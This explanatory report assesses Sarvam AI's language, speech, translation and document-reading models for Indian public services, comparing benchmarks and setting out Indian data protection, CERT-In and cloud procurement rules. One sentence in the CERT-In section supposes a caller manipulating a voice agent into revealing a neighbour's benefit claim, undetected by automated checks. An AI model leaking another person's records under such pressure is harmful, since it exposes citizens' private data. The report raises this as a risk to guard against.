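Sarvam's earlier model, Sarvam-M, shows why the company might have wanted to start again. Sarvam released it in 2025 as a further-trained version of Mistral Small, one of Mistral's open models. According to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam M*, the company first fine-tuned the model on selected questions and answers, partly to reduce political slant and make the answers fit Indian culture better, then rewarded it for answers that a program could check. Sarvam-M kept Mistral's tokeniser, which needs 18.18 tokens for an average word of Odia, a language with tens of millions of speakers. Sarvam has since withdrawn the model from its hosted service.

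Sarvam trained the 30B and 105B from scratch with its own tokeniser. It says it carried out every stage itself in India, from pretraining on trillions of tokens to reinforcement learning. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, August 2026) identifies the hardware as Yotta's Shakti cluster of H100 processors and puts both models in its top category, "fully indigenous". That category requires an Indian organisation to train the model from scratch, on computers in India or under Indian control, with a significant share of Indian data. Agarwal and Jain admit that "significant share" is hard to define, and Sarvam has not said what percentage of its data is Indian. The two researchers work for a Sarvam customer, the authority that runs Aadhaar.

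Sarvam relied on other organizations' hardware, software and research to train its models. The processors and the main training software, NeMo and Megatron-LM, came from Nvidia. The design also draws on published research, as nearly every developer's does, including a compressed attention method introduced by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In its release post, Sarvam also describes a large amount of synthetic training data, meaning text written by a model, but doesn't name the model. Sarvam clearly chose the data and the design and carried out the training itself. It therefore has the staff and methods to train another model, which it couldn't have shown by adapting one of Mistral's.

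The IndiaAI Mission helped pay for the processors. According to Kanchwala, Pratyush Kumar said the programme gave about 20 start-ups access at a 40 per cent discount and paid the subsidy to the cloud companies, not to Sarvam. Faisal (2026), in *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model*, puts Sarvam's subsidy at ₹98.68 crore for 4,096 H100s and says the access ended in March 2026. PIB puts the government's support at ₹246.72 crore. Faisal's figure is almost exactly 40 per cent of that, so PIB probably gave the full price of the computing, and Sarvam paid the other ₹148 crore or so. On that reading, the subsidy for the two models, which any department can use free of charge, was less than one per cent of the Mission's budget.

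### Sarvam's own tests

At the release, Sarvam compared the 105B with three open-weight models of similar size: GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese company Z.ai, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. The 105B scored 90.6 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 87.3 to 90.0 for the others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 78.7, just behind OpenAI's 80.1. The most relevant test for a public service may be Tau2, in which a model uses tools over several steps to handle simulated customer requests. The 105B scored highest on it, with 68.3, followed by OpenAI's model with 65.8.

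Some of the published benchmark scores conflict. On a test of software repairs, the release post lists Qwen3-Next at 34.46, below Sarvam's model, while the model card lists it at 60.9, well above Sarvam's. The post also reports two different scores for the 30B on a mathematics test. The higher score, 88.3, is the same as the 105B's, so somebody probably copied it into the wrong paragraph.

Sarvam tested its models in Indian languages with a benchmark it designed itself, now called IndiVibe. It wrote 110 questions in English, on everyday topics, science, mathematics and programming, and translated them into 22 languages in both native and Latin script. Google's Gemini 3 then compared pairs of answers for fluency, correct script, usefulness and length. Sarvam reports that the 105B won 90 per cent of its comparisons and the 30B 89 per cent. Including Latin script is a strength, since many Indians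 type that way. But because the questions were first written in English, the test is a weak measure of whether a model can answer questions specific to India, such as how a ration card works.

In November Sarvam compared the new 105B-1711 with cheap, fast models from the big American companies. On eight tests of conversational agents it averaged 73.9, almost level with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (74.0) and well above OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna (66.3), according to figures that Kanchwala took from a post on X. The February version had scored 42.6. On Sarvam's measure of Indian languages the score rose even more, from 30.1 to 79.1, according to 葉. The February version had nevertheless won 90 per cent of its comparisons in the spring. The tests differ, so both results can be right, but a buyer who had seen only the earlier publicity would have thought far too highly of the model.

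Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* describes Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest model in its class, so matching it is far from matching Google's best. Sarvam says it matches Flash-Lite at less than a fifth of the price. Its introductory prices, which expire at the end of 2026, are ₹10 per million input tokens and ₹25 per million output tokens. Its headline price of ₹13.75 (about $0.15) per million tokens is based on three input tokens for each output token. A department that runs its own copy would pay for machines and staff instead.

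### Tests by others

An outside evaluation in April was less favorable than Sarvam's own. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave the larger model 18 points on an index that combines several tests. GLM-4.5-Air, which trails the 105B on most tests in Sarvam's tables, scored 23, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 33. The 30B scored 12, against 22 for a Qwen model of similar size. Both the 105B and the 30B beat Sarvam-M, which scored 8. The 105B also did better than GLM-4.5-Air on tasks that involve several steps and tools.

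Sarvam's worst result for government use was on a test of factual recall that penalises wrong answers but lets a model decline to answer. The 105B scored −60 and the 30B −72, because they guessed far more often than they declined. A benefits service can reduce this problem by giving the model the relevant rules with each question, but the model may still guess when the rules don't cover a case. The November version may well be better.

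Agarwal and Jain collected published benchmark scores rather than running their own tests, and found that Sarvam reports far more results than any other Indian developer. They argue that its best results are on tests such as MMLU, which no longer distinguish between strong models. Sarvam trailed well behind on harder tests. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, Sarvam's 105B model scored 49.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 91.2.

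The most useful comparison in Indian languages comes from NVIDIA and AI4Bharat (2026), in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*. AI4Bharat is an Indian research group that specialises in language technology. In October they tested ten open-weight models, including a version of the 105B labelled 1026, between the February and November releases. Some of their results, where higher is better:

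| Test | Sarvam-105B-1026 | Sarvam-30B | Google Gemma 4 31B | Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian examination questions | 84.4 | 74.7 | 87.6 | 90.1 |
| Knowledge of India, in Indian languages | 51.2 | 36.6 | 61.8 | 66.4 |
| Graduate-level science | 72.5 | 59.7 | 84.4 | 88.2 |
| Following exact instructions | 82.9 | 45.5 | 85.0 | 61.1 |
| Usefulness in chat (IndiVibe) | 83.0 | 63.1 | 77.6 | 52.2 |
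| Translation from English, as a judge model scored it | 81.5 | 2.8 | 58.7 | 33.6 |

The 105B model did best on chat and on this translation test, although Gemma beat it on two others. The 105B model trailed on knowledge and reasoning, even on knowledge of India. The 30B model did badly at following exact instructions, which matters for an application that expects a date or a case number in a fixed format.

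None of the parties is quite neutral. Nvidia makes Nemotron and has invested in Sarvam, Sarvam designed IndiVibe, and a Google model judged the chat answers, including those from Google's Gemma. A model also translated many of the questions from English. Native speakers checked a fifth of the translations that had passed the automatic review and accepted only 73 per cent of them. They corrected the rest of that sample, but many faulty questions probably remain among the translations they didn't check. Differences of two or three points in the table mean very little.

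*IndicDBBench* (2026) is a narrower test of how well models turn questions in ordinary language into database queries, which resembles one job in a benefits office. It uses the same tasks in English and five Indian languages. Sarvam-105B scored 7.0 percentage points lower in the Indian languages than in English, about the same drop as two closed OpenAI models and much less than the 18.6 points for Google's older Gemma 3. But it scored only 20 per cent in English, so it lost about a third of its correct answers. With accuracy this low, someone would need to check its queries before a department ran them on live records.

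### A smaller local model or a stronger foreign one

Gemma 4 31B is the most difficult rival for Sarvam because Google also lets anyone download it, so a department could run it inside its own boundary. At one byte per parameter, it needs about 31 GB, less than a third of what the 105B needs, and it did better on most of the October tests. Because it isn't a mixture of experts, it uses all its parameters for every token, about three times as many as Sarvam's model uses. Gemma would probably be cheaper for a small office to run, but the 105B might give a busy phone line more answers per processor.

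The main argument for using a stronger foreign model is that it would make fewer mistakes. Training a model in Bengaluru doesn't help a citizen who loses a pension because the model misread a rule. Sarvam itself doesn't limit customers to its own models. On 16 November it opened Token Factory, a service in India that runs eight open-weight models for customers, six of them Chinese, according to Faisal. Critics said a company with public support should build models instead of hosting other people's. Kumar replied that Sarvam was doing both and had obtained the processors for Token Factory privately.

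The case for the local model rests partly on language. Sarvam's tokeniser makes answers shorter and faster, and the 105B's chat results are good. The case also rests on future supply, because a department can keep today's Gemma for ever but can't make Google release another model or make the next one good at Odia. An Indian company that can train models from scratch would reduce that risk, provided it keeps up and stays in business. Indian engineers could also adapt a foreign model, as Sarvam did with Mistral's, but they would then depend on somebody abroad for each new base model.

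The choice of model can differ by task. Sarvam-105B-1711 looks like a reasonable candidate for talking to callers, which includes finding out what they want, asking for a missing detail and reading back the status of a claim. For working out whether a widow qualifies under a complicated rule, the evidence favours a stronger model, or ordinary software with the rule written into it. The 30B runs on cheap hardware, but its October results suggest that a department should try the compressed 105B first. A department would learn more than it can from any of these tests by trying the models on a few hundred of its own past complaints, in the languages its callers speak, and having staff who know the right answers mark the results.

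## Sarvam's speech, translation and document models

Sarvam's language models read and write only text, so a phone service also needs the company's speech models. Sarvam has separate models for translation and scanned documents.

Voice matters because many people who need public services can't easily use written ones. Sarvam AI's *Introducing Saaras V3* estimates that only about 130 million people in India speak English. In India's last completed census, in 2011, about 74 per cent of people aged seven and over could read and write. Literacy has risen since, but many people still struggle with official forms, especially in a language they don't speak at home. They can make a phone call on a basic handset with no internet connection. India has more than a billion mobile connections, but some people have several and others share a family phone, so a phone number doesn't reliably identify the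 caller.

| Job | Current model | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | Saaras v4 | 22 Indian languages and English |
| Text to speech | Bulbul v4 Flash | 10 Indian languages and English |
| Translation | Sarvam Translate v1 | 22 Indian languages and English |
| Document reading | Sarvam Vision 1.5 | 22 Indian languages and English |

A voice service can cover only the languages that Bulbul supports. Saaras can transcribe a caller's Urdu or Santali, but Bulbul can't generate speech in either language. Urdu speakers would understand most of a reply in Hindi, but Santali speakers might understand none of it.

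### Speech recognition

Saaras accepts recordings or live audio from a call. It converts short slices of sound into numbers that represent their features, then works out the most likely words. The live version processes each slice using only earlier sound as context, so it can start transcribing before the caller finishes a sentence. Sarvam trained version 3 on more than a million hours of audio.

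Sarvam AI's speech model, *Saaras*, can produce five kinds of output, according to its documentation. If a caller reads out a phone number in Hindi, the default is Hindi text with the number in digits. An application can instead request an English translation, a word-for-word transcript, Hindi in Latin letters, or mixed text with English words in Latin letters and Hindi words in their own script. The application can also give version 4 of the model a list of up to 50 names or terms to expect, such as the names of villages in a district.

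Developers usually measure the accuracy of a transcript by its word error rate (WER):

**WER = (S + D + I) / N**

S is the number of wrong words, D the number missing, I the number added, and N the number of words the person spoke. If a caller says "my pension has not come since March" and the transcript reads "my pension has come since last March", "not" is missing and "last" has been added. The rate is therefore (0 + 1 + 1) / 7, or 29 per cent.

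The formula counts both mistakes equally, though the missing "not" reverses the meaning and the extra "last" does little harm. The problem is worse with spoken numbers. If someone says "um so you see my account is four one seven nine" (11 words), a transcript that leaves out "um so you see" has an error rate of 36 per cent but loses nothing important. A transcript that ends in "four one seven five" has an error rate of only 9 per cent but gets the account number wrong.

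Long numbers are especially risky. If a model gets each digit right 99 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get a 12-digit Aadhaar number wrong about 11 per cent of the time. Aadhaar numbers contain a check digit, so software can catch most of these mistakes and ask the caller to repeat the number. An application can also have callers enter numbers on the keypad. Sarvam AI's *Evaluating Indian Language ASR* proposes a separate score for how well a transcript preserves names and numbers, and a department would benefit from asking for that score.

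WER can also penalise a correct transcript. Sarvam gives the example of a caller who says "my phone number is" in Hindi, followed by ten digits. The word-for-word transcript has 14 words, and the default one has five because it writes the number as a single item. A program that compared the two without adjusting the format would report a 71 per cent error rate, although both are right. The same problem arises because writers of Indian languages spell many borrowed English words in several ways.

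### Accuracy with Indian callers

An ordinary phone line samples sound 8,000 times a second, which removes everything above 4,000 hertz. Much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies above that frequency, so a speech model has to rely on context to tell them apart. Callers also switch between Hindi and English mid-sentence, speak dialects that are rare in the training data, and phone from noisy places such as buses and markets. Sarvam says it optimised Saaras for phone audio and mixed speech, but it publishes no separate error rate for either.

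Sarvam tested version 3 on IndicVoices, a public collection of Indian speech recorded in realistic conditions. The error rate was 19.31 per cent across the ten most popular languages, down from about 22 per cent for version 2.5. Roughly one word in five was wrong, missing or added, though some of these errors were probably just spelling differences. As Shivam reported in Business Standard, Sarvam says Saaras beat Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe, Deepgram's Nova-3 and ElevenLabs' Scribe v2. It also says its lead was larger in the other 12 languages, some of which its rivals don't support. In its documentation, Sarvam promises better accuracy from version 4 but gives no error rate.

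Humyn Labs' *BRIDGE Report* ranked 14 speech models differently. Scribe v2 came first with an error rate of 8.5 per cent, followed by Nova-3 with 13.7 and Saaras v3 with 18.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro was just behind Saaras, while Amazon's system had 30.9 and GPT-4o 47.4. However, the report lists 331 beside Scribe and only 85 beside Saaras, which is probably the number of recordings each transcribed. The models may well have been tested on different recordings, and even different languages. The ranking is therefore a poor basis for choosing a supplier, though it is a reason to doubt that Sarvam leads everywhere.

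MeitY runs the Indian government's own language programme, Bhashini, which offers speech models called IndicConformer through AIKosh, the government's library of models and data. The model for north Indian languages has 115 million parameters and a licence that lets anyone use and change it, according to AIKosh's *Indic-Conformer model for ASR*. A model that small could run on very modest hardware. More training data will come from Project Vaani at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc), which plans to record about a million people across all 773 districts it counts in India. IISc's *Capturing the language landscape for an inclusive digital India* says the project hopes to share the results through platforms such as Bhashini.

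The best comparison of IndicConformer with foreign systems is Voice of India, a test that the Indian company Josh Talks built with AI4Bharat and the university IIT Madras. Josh Talks (2026) argues that models with single-digit error rates on academic tests "stumble the moment they meet real callers". The test covers 15 languages, and its error measure accepts any valid spelling of a word. Josh Talks' *Benchmark Report* compares 13 systems on the same 536 hours of audio, with speakers balanced by sex and age.

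In another edition of the *Benchmark Report*, the government-backed IndicConformer did fairly well. Its error rate ranged from 6.1 to 30.1 per cent across 15 languages, and it beat Gemini 3 Flash in 13 of them. OpenAI's GPT Realtime ranged from 10.3 to 39.7 per cent in the languages it covered. Amazon's system beat IndicConformer in 11 of the 12 languages it supports, which is surprising because it did poorly in the BRIDGE test. Rankings depend a lot on the recordings, so a department should test systems on its own calls. This edition's rates are not comparable with Saaras's 19 per cent because its spelling rule is more generous.

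Newer downloadable models may be much better still. Bodhan AI, which develops models with AI4Bharat, reports that its *Indic-Transcribe-core* has an average error rate of 8.7 per cent on Voice of India, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Bodhan AI Releases Four Indic Models for OCR, Translation and Speech*. AI4Bharat helped build both the model and the test, so an outside check would be useful.

### Speech synthesis

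Bulbul converts text to speech. An application sends it up to 2,500 characters of text, a language code and the name of a voice. Bulbul writes out numbers and abbreviations as they are spoken in that language, then generates the audio, at 8,000 samples a second for phone lines. Version 4 Flash offers more than 200 voices in styles such as customer care and banking. According to Sarvam AI's *Bulbul*, nine of the 11 languages have their own voices, while Malayalam and Odia use voices made for other languages. A department in Kerala or Odisha should have native speakers listen to those voices before buying.

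According to the documentation, Bulbul's speech quality drops sharply when Hindi words are written in Latin letters. The language model therefore has to reply in Devanagari, even when the citizen types in Latin letters. Customers can upload a dictionary of pronunciations for the names of schemes, offices and places.

Synthetic speech has no standard measure equivalent to word error rate, so developers play samples to listeners. In a blind third-party study across 11 languages, listeners preferred Bulbul v3 at phone quality, according to Particle.news' *Sarvam AI Launches India‑Tuned Voice and Vision Models*. The study also found few skipped or mispronounced words. A public service also needs to test whether callers can repeat the date and the amount they have just heard.

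### Translation

A voice service can work without a translation model, because Sarvam's language model answers directly in the caller's language. Translation is more useful for letters, notices and case files. Sarvam Translate translates up to 2,000 characters at a time in a formal style, which suits a legal notice but could be hard to follow for a reader with little schooling. For colloquial or mixed language, Sarvam AI's *Sarvam Translate* recommends a separate model, Mayura.

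Sarvam and AI4Bharat built this translation model by adapting Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B, as Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-Translate* explains. Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* says it can translate long documents in 15 of the 22 languages and single paragraphs in all of them.

The most detailed comparison comes from a competitor. Bodhan AI's *Indic Translate* includes scores for Sarvam Translate and for IndicTrans2, an older open model by AI4Bharat, on 1,024 sentences in each direction for every language. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the letters and words match a reference translation. Some of the results:

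| Language | Sarvam, from English | IndicTrans2, from English | Sarvam, into English | IndicTrans2, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 65.3 | 68.2 | 58.6 | 73.0 |
| Hindi | 56.4 | 56.7 | 56.1 | 65.4 |
| Tamil | 50.9 | 49.5 | 50.1 | 59.8 |
| Odia | 48.2 | 43.9 | 54.6 | 66.2 |
| Santali | 40.9 | 33.4 | 43.4 | 45.3 |
| Kashmiri | 35.1 | 40.2 | 50.1 | 60.4 |

The two models each led in 11 of the 22 languages when translating from English, but Sarvam's trailed in all 22 when translating into English. Sarvam's model is therefore a reasonable choice for sending notices to citizens, but a weaker one for officials who need to read citizens' letters in English.

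Bodhan AI also asked people to compare Sarvam Translate with an earlier release of its own model, on 100 sentences per language. They preferred Sarvam slightly more often, 595 times to 541. They called both translations poor for 3 of the Hindi sentences, 31 of the Telugu and 43 of the Manipuri. Whole documents were harder, and on a strict test of meaning and formatting, one AI judge passed 30 per cent of Sarvam's translations and another passed 16 per cent. The same judges passed 63 and 38 per cent of the translations by Bodhan AI's current model. A department should expect to have staff check any translation with legal force.

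### Document reading

Sarvam Vision is a 3-billion-parameter model that reads scans and PDF files. It can return a page's full text with the layout and tables in place. With version 1.5 in July 2026, Sarvam added the ability to extract fields that the department specifies, such as name, date of birth and account number, and return them as a spreadsheet.

Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat compared document models in *IndicOCR* (2026), the release page for their own. They measured word accuracy, which is 100 per cent minus the word error rate.

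| Language | Sarvam Vision, print | Gemini 3.1 Pro, print | Sarvam Vision, handwriting | Gemini 3.1 Pro, handwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 95.7 | 96.3 | 72.3 | 83.1 |
| Tamil | 94.2 | 94.4 | 60.5 | 80.5 |
| Gujarati | 91.6 | 92.8 | 39.2 | 60.0 |
| Odia | 77.5 | 84.8 | 40.6 | 66.7 |
| Santali | 71.9 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Kashmiri | 43.3 | 38.1 | – | – |
| All tested | 86.6 | 80.4 | 55.4 | 72.0 |

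Sarvam Vision had the highest average for print, just ahead of IndicOCR's 86.2. Its lead over Gemini comes entirely from Santali and Manipuri, which Gemini could hardly read. Without those two languages, Gemini averages 88.0 and Sarvam 87.5. Sarvam's model is still a much better choice than Gemini for an office that receives documents in Santali. The Hindi result is very close to the 95.91 that Sarvam AI's *Sarvam Vision* reports from the company's own test of 20,267 samples, which is some reassurance that neither side skewed its numbers.

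Sarvam Vision reads handwriting poorly, getting nearly half the words wrong across 13 languages and about three in five wrong in Gujarati and Odia. People fill in many printed government forms by hand, so the handwritten words are usually the ones that matter, such as the applicant's name, village and account number.

A model can also read every word of a table correctly but put a plot's area beside the wrong owner if the scan is tilted and its lines are faint. On a test of tables in English documents, Sarvam Vision scored 76.8 out of 100 for structure and content, against 83.5 for Gemini and 93.4 for the open model PaddleOCR-VL. Old land records may be hard to digitise accurately, because every model had difficulty with old scans. On a set of English ones, Sarvam Vision scored 49.8 and the best model scored only 51.

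Speed is much less of a problem. IndicOCR reads about six English pages a second on one H100 processor, so it could get through 35 million pages in around two months. Staff would need far longer to check them. A model that reported what it couldn't read would make their work easier. *BharatGen's Patram 1.5 Is a 7B AI That Reads India's Documents* (Faisal, 2026) describes a downloadable model that BharatGen designed to do this. Sarvam may also improve its own models soon, as it promised on 22 November to release new vision and speech models within two weeks.

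### Where the models can run

Sarvam Translate is the easiest of these models to run independently, because anyone can download it. AIKosh (2025) lists it under the GNU General Public License, which permits free use but requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same license.

For the others, Sarvam's documentation describes two options. Customers can send audio and documents to Sarvam's hosted service and pay by use. Since August, they can also run Saaras v3, Bulbul v3 and Sarvam Vision in their own accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the American cloud company, and pay by the hour. Sarvam AI's *Self-Hosted Deployments* says that nothing then goes to Sarvam and that the arrangement suits "air-gapped setups", because the model has no outgoing internet connection.

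That is a loose use of "air-gapped", because the machines belong to Amazon, the customer reaches them through an Amazon account, and Amazon's marketplace handles the licence. A department that chose this option to keep citizens' recordings away from Sarvam would be relying on an American company instead. The model versions are also older. Sarvam set 30 November as the date to retire Bulbul v3 from its hosted voice agents, though other hosted customers can still use it.

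Sarvam can evidently make other arrangements, since it agreed to build a ten-language voice system inside the data centre of the authority that runs Aadhaar, according to PIB. A pilot on Sovereign Core would probably need a similar private contract for Saaras and Bulbul, and neither company has said what the terms would be. Sarvam's open-weight language models therefore give a department less security than they otherwise would. It could keep using them without Sarvam's permission, but it might lose the models that let callers speak to them.

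A department could avoid this dependence by downloading substitutes such as IndicConformer for speech recognition and IndicOCR for documents. It should check the licences first. IndicOCR is free for governments, but its licence forbids automated decisions that affect someone's legal rights without human oversight. A benefits office, for example, couldn't use it to reject claims without a person involved.

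## Indian rules the system must meet

IBM describes the joint offering as "aligned with the country's regulatory, security, and operational requirements" but doesn't name any of them. For a government department in December 2026, the main binding rules come from the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national cybersecurity agency. A data protection law will add many more duties on 13 May 2027. A pilot that starts now could well come under that law before it becomes a working service.

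### The data protection law and its start dates

Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023. MeitY, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, issued the detailed rules in November 2025. The official text, India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), lists three start dates:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions, the Data Protection Board and the power to make rules |
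| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers |
| 13 May 2027 | Nearly everything else, including the grounds for using data, security duties, breach notices, citizens' rights, transfers abroad and penalties |

A consent manager is a company that lets people give and withdraw consent to many organisations in one place. Companies apply to the Data Protection Board, but the ministry had named no Board members when it opened registration, according to *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026). The ministry had advertised for a chairperson and four members on 6 May. *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (Hindustan Times, 2026) cites an official as saying that the appointments were still not final on 14 November. If the delay lasts until the following May, departments will have to report breaches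 to a Board with no chairperson or members.

Until then, rules from 2011 on sensitive personal data remain in place. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates notes that the Act will replace them. The rules apply to companies, so they cover a bank that joins a pilot, but they don't cover ministries.

A provision of the Act already in force amends India's freedom of information law to let public bodies refuse requests for any personal information. The earlier exemption was narrower, so a journalist who asks a department how its voice agent handled particular complaints may now have more trouble getting an answer.

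### When a department may use personal data

The Act calls an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data a "data fiduciary", and this includes government bodies. A company that handles data on the fiduciary's behalf is a "data processor". If a pensions department hires a cloud company to operate Sovereign Core, the cloud company is a processor. Sarvam would be one too if the department sent callers' audio to Sarvam's hosted service. IBM probably wouldn't be, as long as it only supplied software and its support staff never saw the data. The department remains responsible for how its processors handle the data, regardless of its contracts with them.

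A fiduciary may process personal data only with the person's consent or for one of the "legitimate uses" the Act lists. Consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. The request must come with a notice, available in English or any of the 22 scheduled languages, as the person chooses. Bulbul supports only ten of those 22, so a phone service that relied on consent would need a written notice or a human speaker for the other twelve.

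For benefits, a department can often do without fresh consent. The Act lets government bodies use personal data to provide a subsidy, benefit, service, certificate, licence or permit in two situations:

- The person has already consented to the use of her data, by any government body, for any such benefit.
- The data is in a government database or register that the central government has named for this purpose.

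In the Act's example, a pregnant woman signs up for a maternity programme, and the government may then use her data to see whether she qualifies for other benefits. Similarly, a widow who consented when she applied for a pension might later get a call about a housing subsidy. This could help people who don't know what they are entitled to, but it also means that consent given to one department can let others use a person's records.

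MeitY's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) requires the department to use only the data it needs for the benefit and to make reasonable efforts to keep that data accurate. The department must also tell the person that it is using her data, whom to ask about it, and how to exercise her rights.

Those conditions would make it hard for a department to give Sarvam its call recordings to improve Saaras. The recordings would help a speech model learn local dialects, but the department doesn't need a better model to pay a widow's pension. It could ask callers for consent, or try the Act's exemption for research, which covers data not used to make decisions about a particular person. The Act doesn't specify whether training a commercial product counts as research, so a careful department would settle that in writing before sharing anything.

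### What the department has to do with the data

When a department is likely to use data in a decision about someone, it must ensure that the data is complete, accurate and consistent. This duty applies to call transcripts, which are personal data. Sarvam's speech recognition model, Saaras v3, got roughly one word in five wrong in the company's own test, so a department that used raw transcripts to decide eligibility would find it difficult to show that it had met this duty. Reading the important details back to the caller would be a sensible precaution.

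MeitY's rules also set minimum security measures, including encryption or masking, access controls and logs, backups, and security terms in contracts with processors. The Board can impose penalties of up to ₹250 crore for inadequate security and up to ₹200 crore for failing to report a breach. The penalties go into the Consolidated Fund of India, the central government's main account, so a fine on a central ministry would return to the government that paid it. The Act provides no compensation for affected citizens.

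The department has to keep the personal data it processes, and the related logs, for at least a year. On a plain reading, this includes call recordings. At 8,000 one-byte samples a second, a five-minute call takes up 2.4 MB, so a year of recordings at 10,000 such calls a day takes up about 9 TB. The disks are cheap, but the department couldn't delete a recording once it had dealt with the call, so it would have to protect a year of conversations about people's health, debts and family disputes.

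A breach includes theft, accidental disclosure, and loss of data or of access to it, so a failure that locks staff out of the pension records might count. The department must report every breach, however small. It must tell the Board and every affected person without delay, and send the Board a fuller account within 72 hours. It has to contact people through an account or a means of communication they have registered. For a pensioner who can't read, an automated call in her own language would be more useful than a text message.

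Callers under 18 need a parent's verifiable consent, with some exceptions, and some people with disabilities need a legal guardian's. The government has already clarified these requirements and the rules on data audits, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026).

### Exemptions for government bodies

The Act gives citizens rights to see a summary of their data, correct it and have it erased, but these rights are weaker against the government. The rights to a summary and to correction apply only where the person consented to the use of the data or volunteered it, so someone whose details came from a government register may have no right under the Act to see them. Government bodies don't have to erase data on request. Where the right to correction applies, they must correct mistakes unless they use the data for a purpose that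 involves no decision about the person. For benefits, MeitY's standards also let a department keep data only as long as the benefit or another law requires.

A broader exemption covers processing to prevent, detect or investigate an offence or any other breach of the law. The organisation remains responsible for its processors and must keep the data secure, but most other duties, including the duty of accuracy, do not apply. This is a serious gap, because a department using a model to search for fraudulent pension claims could argue that it need not ensure its data is accurate, even though a false match might cause someone to lose their pension. The duty would apply if the department used the same model to answer questions about pensions.

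The central government can also exempt a public body from the whole Act, on grounds such as national security and public order. During the first five years after the Act's commencement, it can exempt any organisation from any provision, for as long as it chooses. An ordinary benefits department would need a specific order to be exempted.

### CERT-In's rules on incidents and logs

CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) already requires government organisations, as well as companies and data centres, to report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them or hearing about them. Reportable incidents include data leaks, probing of critical networks, attacks on e-governance applications, and suspicious activity that affects AI systems.

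Suppose that at nine on a Friday evening in June 2027, staff discover that an intruder has copied pension records. They have until three in the morning to report it to CERT-In. They must also inform the Data Protection Board and the affected pensioners without delay, and give the Board a fuller account by nine on Monday evening. A department that closes for the weekend therefore needs someone on call with the authority to report the breach.

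Staff may also miss an incident. If a caller gets the voice agent to reveal a neighbour's claim, the platform's automated checks might all pass, so someone would have to review conversations to find the leak.

CERT-In also requires organisations to keep logs from all computer systems for a rolling 180 days, within Indian jurisdiction. Sovereign Core can hold its own logs inside the boundary, but the department must also keep logs from its telephone system, routers and older databases. From May, the department should keep access logs for a year to satisfy the data protection rules.

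Organisations have to synchronise their clocks with servers at the National Informatics Centre or the National Physical Laboratory, or with servers that take their time from those. This lets investigators line up events from different systems. An air-gapped installation, which has no outside connection, would need its own time server, set from one of the official sources.

### Whether data has to stay in India

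No general Indian law requires all data to stay in India. The 2023 Act allows transfers to any country unless the central government restricts them, and neither the Act nor MeitY's rules name a restricted country. Under the rules, the government can also set conditions on giving data to foreign states or bodies they control. It can list kinds of data that "significant" fiduciaries, which it selects for the volume or sensitivity of their data, must keep in India. The provisions on transfers start in May 2027, and stricter rules in other laws will continue to apply.

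The belief comes closest to the truth with those other rules, such as CERT-In's rule on logs, though even that is disputed. According to the legal guide Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), the agency's own explanation, *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022*, allows organisations to store logs abroad if they can produce them within a reasonable time. The law firm Linklaters points out that the next answer in the FAQs requires some logs to stay in India, and doubts that the agency meant to relax the rule. The FAQs also state that they aren't a legal document and don't change the law. A department should therefore keep its logs in India, which Sovereign Core makes easy if the machines are there.

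The rule for payment data is stricter. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, requires authorised payment system providers to store all of it in India, according to Chambers. For cross-border transactions, they may also keep a copy of the domestic part abroad.

Insurers must keep their policy and claims records in data centres in India. A 2023 framework from the Securities and Exchange Board of India, which supervises brokers and funds, requires regulated firms that use cloud services to keep their data in India and choose MeitY-approved providers. RBI's rules on outsourced IT, also from 2023, deal more with responsibility than location. A bank remains answerable for work it hands to a supplier, and needs audit rights and an exit plan. Regulators often reissue these rules, so a firm should check the current text before signing a contract.

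These financial rules affect the choice between running the platform and renting it. A bank that installs Sovereign Core in its own data centre has bought software, so most of the outsourcing rules will barely apply. If a cloud company operates the platform for it, the bank has to negotiate inspections, incident reports and an exit in the contract, because the control plane can't supply them.

### MeitY's approval of cloud providers

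India's IT ministry, MeitY, keeps a list of approved cloud providers, and government departments normally buy cloud services from them. Its conditions for approval have included keeping services and data in India. Departments that rent cloud capacity therefore usually have to keep their data in India, even though the data protection law doesn't require it. A department with its own data centre doesn't need an approved provider.

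Approval applies to particular services, and announcements can be imprecise about which ones are approved. In its May announcement with Yotta, IBM calls Shakti Cloud, where it plans to offer Sovereign Core, "MeitY-empanelled infrastructure". But the description of Yotta at the end of the release mentions approval only for Yntraa, a different Yotta cloud. Both clouds may be empanelled, or Shakti may use approved facilities. A department should ask for the certificate for the exact service and data centre it will use.

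### India's AI governance guidelines

India has no general AI law. In November 2025, MeitY published the India AI Governance Guidelines, which set out seven principles, including accountability, fairness and systems that people can understand. The guidelines recommend voluntary measures and rely on existing laws for enforcement. Ignoring them would not itself break any rule, but a department that did so might struggle to defend itself if its voice agent wrongly turned people away.

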